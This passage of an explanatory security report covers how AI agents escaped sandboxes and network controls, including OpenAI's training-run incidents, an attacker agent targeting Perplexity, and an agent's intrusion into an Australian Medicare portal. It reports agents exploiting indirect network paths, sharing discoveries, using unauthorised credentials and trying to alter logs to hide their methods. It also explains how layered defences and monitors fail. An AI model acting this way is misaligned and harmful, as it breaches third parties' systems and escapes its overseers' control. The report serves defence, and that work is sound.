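Zero trust therefore removes links based on a machine's location but does much less about those based on a credential. If the wholesaler's agent and billing software share an account, and the agent's machine is in good condition, a request from the agent to the billing system can pass every check. The policy also has to check the right thing, since checking the package store's identity doesn't reveal which agent caused the store to make a request.

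### When a permitted service fetches pages for the agent

OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access in July, but they could use a package store that did. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when an agent can exploit a service that provides an indirect path. In the graph, OpenAI had removed the link from the sandbox to the internet but kept the links from the sandbox to the store and from the store to the internet.

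An agent can use such a path if the store accepts outside addresses in its requests, whether by design or because of a flaw:

1. The agent sends the store a request that contains an outside address.
2. The store contacts that address using its own network access.
3. The firewall confirms that the store may connect to the internet, and lets the request through.
4. The store returns the result to the agent.

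The firewall has no information about who started the request, so a stricter rule for the sandbox wouldn't help. The operator has to limit the store instead. The operator could allow the store to contact only the public package sites it needs, and enforce this on a separate gateway in case an agent takes over the store. Or another machine could copy approved packages into the store on a schedule, so that an agent's request never causes an outside connection.

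Operators can easily overlook basic network services, such as the lookups that translate web names into network addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the filtering of these lookups and used them to exchange messages with a public chatbot.

McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, argues that having fewer paths between a sensitive environment and the internet leaves fewer unknown flaws worth finding. He was writing for Sophos, which sells security products, but this advice doesn't require buying any. The unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store would have been much less useful to the agents if the store had no route to the internet.

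### Perplexity's account of a failed attack

Websites that fetch pages for their users have a similar problem in the other direction, because an outsider can ask such a site to fetch an address inside the company's own network. A common target is the cloud provider's internal service that gives machines their credentials.

Perplexity, an AI search company, says an attacker's agent spent about two weeks in October and November 2026 trying to get credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. After slow reconnaissance, it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes on 2 November and two smaller bursts the next day. It also searched Perplexity's cloud storage for thousands of likely file names. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the attacker used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxy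 addresses to avoid being blocked.

According to Perplexity, every attempt failed, partly because of when its software checks addresses. Software that fetches links commonly checks an address before contacting it. An attacker who controls a domain name can point it to a harmless public address during the check and to an internal one a moment later, when the software connects. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) quotes Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, as saying that its software looks up the name and checks the resulting address when it connects. Changing where the name points after that has no effect.

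Rashidi's review describes a related gap in Claude Code. Versions before a 2025 fix asked the user whether to trust a project, but could run the project's code before the user had agreed.

The attacker did better elsewhere. Perplexity found an exposed server with the attacker's files, which recorded intrusions at two companies that it did not name:

- At one company, the agent found a customer's OAuth token in the history of a code repository. Someone had deleted the token from the current code but had not revoked it. The agent used it to take control of the customer's workspace and obtain temporary cloud credentials, but these did not include permission to use Bedrock.
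- At the other, it logged in to an exposed management interface on a demonstration system and installed a program that ran its commands. Over 15 hours, it collected stored passwords and cloud credentials, but the attempts to reach Bedrock failed.

Least privilege seems to have saved the first company from paying for the attacker's use of AI models. It did not prevent the intrusion, and the customer still lost control of a workspace.

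All of this comes from Perplexity, which has an interest in reporting that its defences held. Showing that nothing got through is also harder than documenting a break-in. Perplexity acknowledged that the server was probably one part of a larger operation and that the agent's notes might overstate its success. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that the company afterwards blocked the name-lookup services the attacker had used and tightened its network controls, so it evidently saw room for improvement.

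### How much do independent layers add?

After July, OpenAI advised organisations to protect each security goal with several overlapping and independent controls, on the assumption that any one of them may fail. A short calculation shows what such layers can achieve and what the result depends on. Suppose a network has three layers of protection, and assume that:

- an agent has to get past all three in the same try;
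- each layer fails in 10 per cent of tries;
- the failure of one layer doesn't make another more likely to fail; and
- each try starts afresh, with nothing learned from earlier ones.

All three layers then fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of tries, or once in 1,000. The chance of at least one breach in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

After 700 tries, the agent's chance of success is about 50 per cent. With a single layer, it would reach roughly the same chance after 7 tries, and with two layers after about 70. Each added layer therefore means the agent needs about ten times as many tries.

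Agents can make 700 requests very quickly. At its average rate on 2 November, Perplexity's attacker needed about 11 seconds. But requests aren't all independent tries. If each of the 48,000 requests had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, they would almost certainly not all have failed. Many of them repeated the same few ideas with small changes, and a correctly written check rejects every version of an idea. The calculation should therefore count only new approaches, and an agent has far fewer of those than it has requests.

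The 10 per cent figure is also an assumption. Of the 39 papers on agent security in Rashidi's review, only one dealt mainly with egress control, and researchers had almost never compared isolation with access control on the same benchmark. Operators therefore have little published evidence for estimating how often each layer fails.

The assumption that the layers fail independently is even more doubtful, because they often use the same software. In October, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on affected systems, including some that use Node.js, which runs web applications, or Envoy, which directs network traffic. A company could have this flaw in both an application and the gateway meant to contain that application.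 Layers can also share an administrator's password or a configuration tool.

Even a rare shared flaw changes the result a great deal. Suppose each layer still fails in 10 per cent of tries, but in 1 per cent of tries the agent finds a flaw that opens all three together. In the other 99 per cent, each layer has to fail on its own about 9.1 per cent of the time to keep its overall rate at 10 per cent. The chance of a breach in any one try is then

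0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011

That is about one in 93 instead of one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw.

Agents that share discoveries also break the assumption that each try starts afresh. If one agent finds a way past a layer and every later agent can use it, the agents can beat the three layers one at a time instead of all in one try. Each layer takes 10 tries on average, so all three take 30 instead of 1,000.

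| Assumption | Tries needed for an even chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Independent layers, and every try starts afresh | 693 |
| A shared flaw opens all three layers in 1% of tries | 65 |
| Agents keep every discovery, and beaten layers stay beaten | 27 |

OpenAI's agents kept discoveries on a message board in July. Cairn, the open-source attack software that Perplexity's attacker used, is designed to keep a record of discoveries. It stores what agents learn as "facts" and bases new tasks on them. Help Net Security reports that Perplexity found 37 lines of attack that the agent had marked as dead ends, and that later tasks had used 19 of them as starting points for something new.

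Extra layers still help, since a single layer would fall sooner. But an operator probably gains more from a layer with different software and a different administrator than from a second copy of the same firewall. An operator can also restore beaten layers between attempts by repairing flaws, replacing credentials and clearing storage that agents have used. This moves the agents back toward the first row of the table if the operator does it faster than they make new discoveries.

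### OpenAI's rebuilt research network

OpenAI's August report set out a new network design with more independent layers. High-risk code would run in virtual machines, with separate network rules for the sandbox and the whole cluster. OpenAI would limit outbound connections to approved destinations and give high-risk workloads only a cached copy of the internet. Other research could fetch live pages case by case. Gateways and firewalls would enforce the rules, and further controls would stop workloads from changing them.

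The name-lookup incident came less than a month later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October. On 23 October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a stricter approach. OpenAI now trains these models, and runs most of its evaluations, without live internet access. The models search and browse an "offline world" of stored web pages instead. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added blocks at two independent layers and restricted name lookups to approved domains and types of record. Staff still need connections to run and monitor the experiments, so the environment is not completely cut off.

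To test the design, OpenAI gave teams of agents isolated copies of its infrastructure, along with code and configuration details, and had them try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says these weaknesses let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI tightened its network restrictions and, The Straits Times reports, fixed the software flaws before training resumed.

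This was a demanding test, since few outside attackers would start with the code and configuration. OpenAI says only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or easy to notice. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

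### What isolation costs

Agents need software packages, search results and outside services to do much of their work, so closing any route to them hampers that work. OpenAI says that securing its research environments has caused "great cost and delays". Complete isolation would be more disruptive. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would practically require research teams to move into the data centres. As a compromise, OpenAI lets its researchers work remotely while the models use only the offline copy. Anthropic had cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations about two weeks earlier.

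Stronger separation can also slow an agent down, though not always by much. Rashidi describes IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party components apart and lets them interact only through controlled interfaces. In tests, its performance overhead was less than 30 per cent for most queries.

Operators who can't isolate an agent completely have three main ways to give it limited access:

| Method | What the agent can use | Main cost | Remaining risk |
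|---|---|---|---|
| Cached copies | Packages and pages saved earlier | Someone has to choose and update them | Hostile text or software in the copy |
| Approved destinations | Live services on a list | Someone has to maintain the list | Data leaving through an approved service |
| Case-by-case access | Live pages or services for one task | Delays and staff time | A careless or mistaken approval |

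Cached copies give the strongest protection if the cache never fetches a missing item when an agent requests it. Otherwise, the cache becomes another indirect path to the internet. Waiting before copying new releases can also keep out malicious ones. The two malicious LiteLLM releases in March stayed on the public package index for about 40 minutes, so a cache that waited a day would probably have missed them. The same delay would hold back urgent security fixes, so an administrator would need a way to let those through sooner.

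A cache can't replace a service that has to respond to new data. If the wholesaler's agent uses the outside analysis service, the wholesaler has to approve that service as a destination and accept that complaints will leave its network. It can limit the damage by allowing only the addresses and kinds of request that the analysis needs. A general-purpose site where anyone can open an account is much riskier to approve.

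Case-by-case access suits needs that nobody could predict, such as checking a recall notice on an unfamiliar manufacturer's website. A person or a separate program could fetch that one page and pass it to the agent, so the agent would never connect to the site itself. The wholesaler would probably use all three methods: cached packages, an approved analysis service and occasional requests for single pages. Each exception should expire when the task that needed it ends. Otherwise the list of approved destinations will keep growing, and someone will have to add the new links to the graph.

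## How is misuse noticed, cut off and reported across organisations?

An organisation may not notice that an outside agent is using one of its credentials. India's national incident-response team, CERT-In, described several such cases in an advisory on 15 October 2026. AI developers had told CERT-In that their models, during research and evaluation, had reached live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations had detected the access, which the developers found in every case during an internal review.

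The agents got in through credentials exposed in application settings and public code repositories, and through cloud roles with too many permissions. Logging in with a working credential doesn't trigger the alerts that repeated failed logins do. Agents also found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, so the organisations had more than one chance to notice.

An unnamed senior official later told The Indian Express that the models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the damage was relatively limited because the companies raised the alarm in time. Neither company responded to the newspaper.

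### What a log has to record

Suppose the wholesaler discovers that somebody read 400 complaints at 02:14. A basic database log has the account, the query and the time. To trace the query to a person, investigators need more:

| The entry records | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reviewer, version 3 | Check which instructions and tools it had |
| Run | Task 5127 | Separate this task from the reviewer's other work |
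| Credential | Fingerprint of the token | Cancel the right token and look for its other uses |
| Responsible person | Amira, who started the task | Ask whether she wanted this |
| Origin | Address of the requesting machine | Spot a token in use from somewhere new |
| Operation and result | Read 400 complaints; allowed | Work out what left the database |

The log should contain a fingerprint of the token (a short code computed from it) instead of the token itself, which anyone reading the log could use.

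No single system has all these details. The database receives the token but not the conversation that led to the query. The agent's scaffolding has the conversation but may not record which rows the database searched. If the scaffolding attaches the task number to every request, investigators can match the two logs.

An outside agent using a leaked credential won't supply its real task number, so the victim's log will show the credential's owner, and only the agent's operator can connect the log entry to a specific run. OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were investigating the same intrusion by comparing their findings.

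Agents also must not be able to change the logs. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message records to hide how they had obtained a flag. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. OpenAI told an Australian agency about one intrusion 83 days after it happened. By then, an agency that kept logs for only 60 days would have deleted the ones covering the intrusion.

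Even with a complete log, someone still has to find the misuse in it. Suppose the wholesaler's agents send 100,000 requests a day and 10 of them are misuse. A detector that catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate requests would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which 9 would be real. Detection is harder with agents because their legitimate behaviour varies so much. Reading 400 complaints at two in the morning would be odd for Amira but might be normal for her agent.

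### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential produces far fewer false alarms because it gives access to nothing, so no employee or program has a reason to use it. The wholesaler could put a fake billing password in a settings file on the agent's machine and have the billing system raise an alarm when anyone tries it. If each machine has a different decoy, the alarm also shows which file the intruder read.

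Decoys can catch the wholesaler's own agent as well as an intruder. If the pump agent finds the fake password and uses it to try to look up a missing serial number, the wholesaler learns, without harm to any real system, that its agent uses credentials nobody gave it.

In the July intrusion, an agent found and tested 14 Hugging Face tokens on the morning of 10 July. If one of them had been a decoy, the test would probably have alerted Hugging Face almost 19 hours before the first of its workers disclosed its settings.

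A decoy credential reveals only an intruder who tries to use it. An agent that already has a working credential may never need another, and a cautious one may avoid a password that looks too convenient. A company's own security scanner can cause false alarms by testing every password it finds. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but does not describe them.

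### OpenAI's new escalation rules

The operator of an agent has evidence that a victim lacks, because it can read the agent's written reasoning. After July, OpenAI expanded its use of automatic monitors that examine this reasoning and the agent's actions. It also set rules for what happens when a monitor finds something:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after the concerning activity surfaces.
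2. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour. They can end the experiment.
3. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

The third rule, which makes uncertainty a reason to stop a run, is the most important change. On 27 June, on-call staff identified what the agents were doing and let the run continue. They weren't especially uncertain, since they had correctly traced the alert to a hacking test. The rule will change little if staff can still dismiss an alert because a hacking test is expected to look like hacking. OpenAI is also writing severity levels that cover unauthorised coordination between runs and attempts to get around boundaries, which should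 make such a dismissal harder.

The two half-hour periods could add up to an hour, much less than the 13 hours the agents took to spread across Hugging Face's clusters. But the company's production credentials were on the message board within 26 minutes of their disclosure, so the rules work best if the monitors catch an earlier step, such as an agent's first attempt to leave its sandbox.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this claim after it had studied the attack, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised. A page would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run.

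According to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*, CERT-In advises developers to terminate an agent automatically, before investigating, if it accesses a third party's systems or discovers or uses an unauthorised credential. An independent human operator should have the authority to stop or restart the agent. Automatic termination protects outsiders better than a 30-minute discussion does, but it would interrupt some harmless work. For example, the pump agent would have to stop whenever it found a password that a customer had pasted into a complaint.

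### What short token lifetimes buy

An expiry time limits the harm from a stolen token even if nobody notices the theft. A token stolen at a random moment in its life has, on average, half its life left. If the token lasts T hours and the intrusion takes h hours, the chance that the token outlasts the intrusion is 1 − h/T, or zero if T is shorter than h.

This table again uses 13 hours for the intrusion:

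| Token lifetime | Average time left | Chance of lasting another 13 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 6 months | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 98.2% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 45.8% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% |

Cutting a token's lifetime from a year to a month hardly affects an intrusion this fast. It does help against old leaks, because a token left in a code repository last spring will have expired. To interrupt the intrusion itself, the lifetime has to be close to or shorter than the intrusion's length. With one-hour tokens, the intruder would need at least 13, even if it stole each one the moment it was issued.

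Thirty minutes is still long enough to copy a large table, so a short lifetime limits a theft without preventing it. The arithmetic also assumes that the intruder can't get a replacement when the token expires. There are three common ways to get one:

- **A renewal token.** Many programs hold a second, longer-lived token that they exchange for new access tokens. An intruder who steals both can keep renewing.
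- **Control of the machine.** Hugging Face's workers used temporary cloud credentials. The agents' control script sent back a set whenever it started on a worker, so each newly compromised worker supplied fresh ones.
- **The signing key.** OpenAI's agents made themselves a new administrator token this way on 19 July. OpenAI points out that they therefore didn't need to keep a program running inside its package store.

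Waiting for a token to expire achieves nothing in these cases. The owner has to cancel the renewal token, rebuild the machine or replace the key.

### What revocation can still stop

A token can be revoked before it expires, but a service will reject it early only if it checks for revocation. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, which can be up to an hour for a one-hour token. To reject it sooner, the service can check with the issuer on every request, which makes it depend on the issuer being available, or regularly download a list of revoked tokens.

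Even immediate revocation affects only what hasn't happened yet. Zhou and Zhang argue that its effect depends on how far each operation has progressed. Suppose the employee withdraws the pump agent's permissions in the middle of its work:

| State of the work | What revocation does | What the wholesaler still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read a complaint | Blocks the read | Nothing |
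| The report is waiting in a mail queue | Stops it only if the queue checks permission again | Clear the queue, or add that check |
| The agent has ordered a test pump | Nothing | Ask the supplier to cancel |
| The agent has sent an order but received no reply | Blocks a second attempt | Ask the supplier whether the first order went through |
| The analysis company has the complaints | Blocks further transfers | Ask the company to delete its copy |

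The last three rows depend on another company's cooperation, so the wholesaler should keep its record of each request and the permission behind it, even after revoking the credential.

### Revocation through a chain of agents

The pump agent may have passed some of its authority to other agents, which have their own tokens and can continue after it stops. Cancelling those tokens too could disrupt the work of other employees who rely on the same agents. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) sets out a method for deciding who should lose access.

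They draw the agents as a graph in which each link is a delegation. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as an employee. When somebody withdraws a delegation e from the graph G, the agents to cut off are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here, reach(G) is the set of agents that have authority, and the backslash means "leaving out". The formula gives the agents that had authority before the withdrawal but not afterwards.

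Suppose Amira's and Ben's agents both delegate to a translation agent, which delegates to an agent at the analysis company. The wholesaler could apply Liu and colleagues' rule or one of two simpler ones:

| Withdrawn delegation | Their rule cuts off | Cutting off everyone further down the chain | Cutting off only the wholesaler's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira's agent to the translator | Nobody | Translator and outside agent | Translator |
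| Both delegations to the translator | Translator and outside agent | Translator and outside agent | Translator |

In the first row, both simpler rules interrupt Ben's work for no reason. In the second, the rule that covers only the wholesaler's own agents lets the outside agent keep access that nobody grants any more.

In the second row, withdrawing either delegation alone cuts off nobody, because the other remains. If software works out the two withdrawals separately from the original graph and combines the results, the translator keeps its access despite having lost both sources of authority. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21 per cent of cases. Recalculating from the updated graph after each withdrawal avoids the error. This matters most during an incident, when an administrator may cancel many delegations at once.

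Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals of access in workflows they had built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. Cutting off every agent further down the chain gave the correct result in 35.7 per cent of cases. Stopping at the company's boundary was correct in 49.0 per cent, but missed an outside agent in all 880 cases where one should have lost access. Their own rule was always correct because they had used it to define the correct result. The percentages depend on the workflows chosen for the test, so they don't show how often real companies would make these mistakes.

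In VERA, the delegating agent's company signs each delegation, and the receiving agent's company signs a list of the delegations it has accepted. An outside company can then check who should lose access without asking a central server. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the check took about half a second.

VERA does not send notice of a withdrawal, so the analysis company's agent can continue until its owner learns of it. The rule also assumes that one valid delegation is enough, so a company that requires two approvals would need a different formula. The surviving delegation must also cover the same permission. Otherwise, the translator could keep reading Amira's complaints because Ben had let it read invoices.

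It is right to preserve shared agents when an employee finishes a task or changes jobs. But if hostile text has misled the translator, or a thief has its key, the wholesaler should cut it off completely, even if others rely on it. Liu and colleagues accept that a compromised key calls for this broader revocation. When an administrator doesn't yet know whether an agent is compromised, interrupting Ben's work for an hour usually does less harm than leaving a compromised agent connected.

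### The Medicare portal

A company can revoke its own credentials only after it learns of an intrusion. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not find out for almost three months.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information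 or credentials.

The agent used no account or password, so tighter control of credentials would not have kept it out. The portal failed to treat outside input only as data, and nobody noticed the result. These are the main delays, in Australian time:

| Event | Date (2026) | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June UTC) | |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
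| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing what it called "billions" of past runs. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Services Australia told the country's cyber security centre on 15 September. But the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials learned of the incident only nine days after OpenAI's email.

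Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Both complaints are fair. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. But the longest delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything, and only better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency could have shortened it.

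### Who has to tell whom

Laws on data breaches mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data. Laws on AI incidents put it on the developer, but generally require a report to a government body and concentrate on serious harm. An agent that quietly reads business records can fall between them:

| Rule | Who has to report | To whom | How a quiet intrusion may escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
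| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware | The data protection authority, and sometimes the people affected | The victim is unaware, or the records contain no personal data |
| India's cyber incident rule | Indian organisations, within six hours of noticing | CERT-In | The victim never notices |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The intrusion doesn't count as a "serious incident" |
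| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, normally within 15 days of discovery | The state's emergency services office | Nobody is hurt and there is no catastrophic risk |

The deadlines in the first two rows start when the victim becomes aware of the incident, and none of the Indian organisations became aware on their own. The two AI laws could apply to the developer, which does know about the incident, but they don't require it to inform the organisation its agent entered. If the developer's logs contain personal data from the victim, the developer may also have duties under data protection law, but these would not help a company that had lost only engineering drawings or confidential bids.

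OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they could then choose whether to report them, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's review and announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents. He plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose penalties.

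The recommendation is more cautious than the announcement. It asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not set a deadline for these reports, and it published the recommendations without the review's findings.

Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies are expected to receive some protection from penalties if they report in time. Some protection makes sense because the developer may be the only party that knows about an intrusion, and a heavy penalty for admitting one would discourage it from looking. Too much protection would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent further intrusions. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but its evidence is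 weak, since the police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

A notice also has to give the victim enough information to act. Eurasia Review suggests that it identify the system, the approximate time, the data or operations the agent reached, the credential or method it used, how the operator stopped it and what evidence the operator kept. The notice should separate established facts from guesses. If another company's agent had used the wholesaler's billing password, such a notice would let the wholesaler cancel the password and search its logs for anyone else who had used it. The article favours confidential notices over automatic publication, which could expose flaws that the victim hasn't fixed and discourage researchers from reporting mistakes.

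CERT-In asks developers to notify both CERT-In and the affected organisation. If one notice goes to an unattended mailbox, the victim may still hear through the other. Notifying both also helps when the developer has no relationship with the victim. In one of the Indian cases, agents working with information from an American company reached the systems of a Noida IT firm that did back-office work for that company. If the developer had told only the American company, the Noida firm would have had to rely on its client to pass on the warning.
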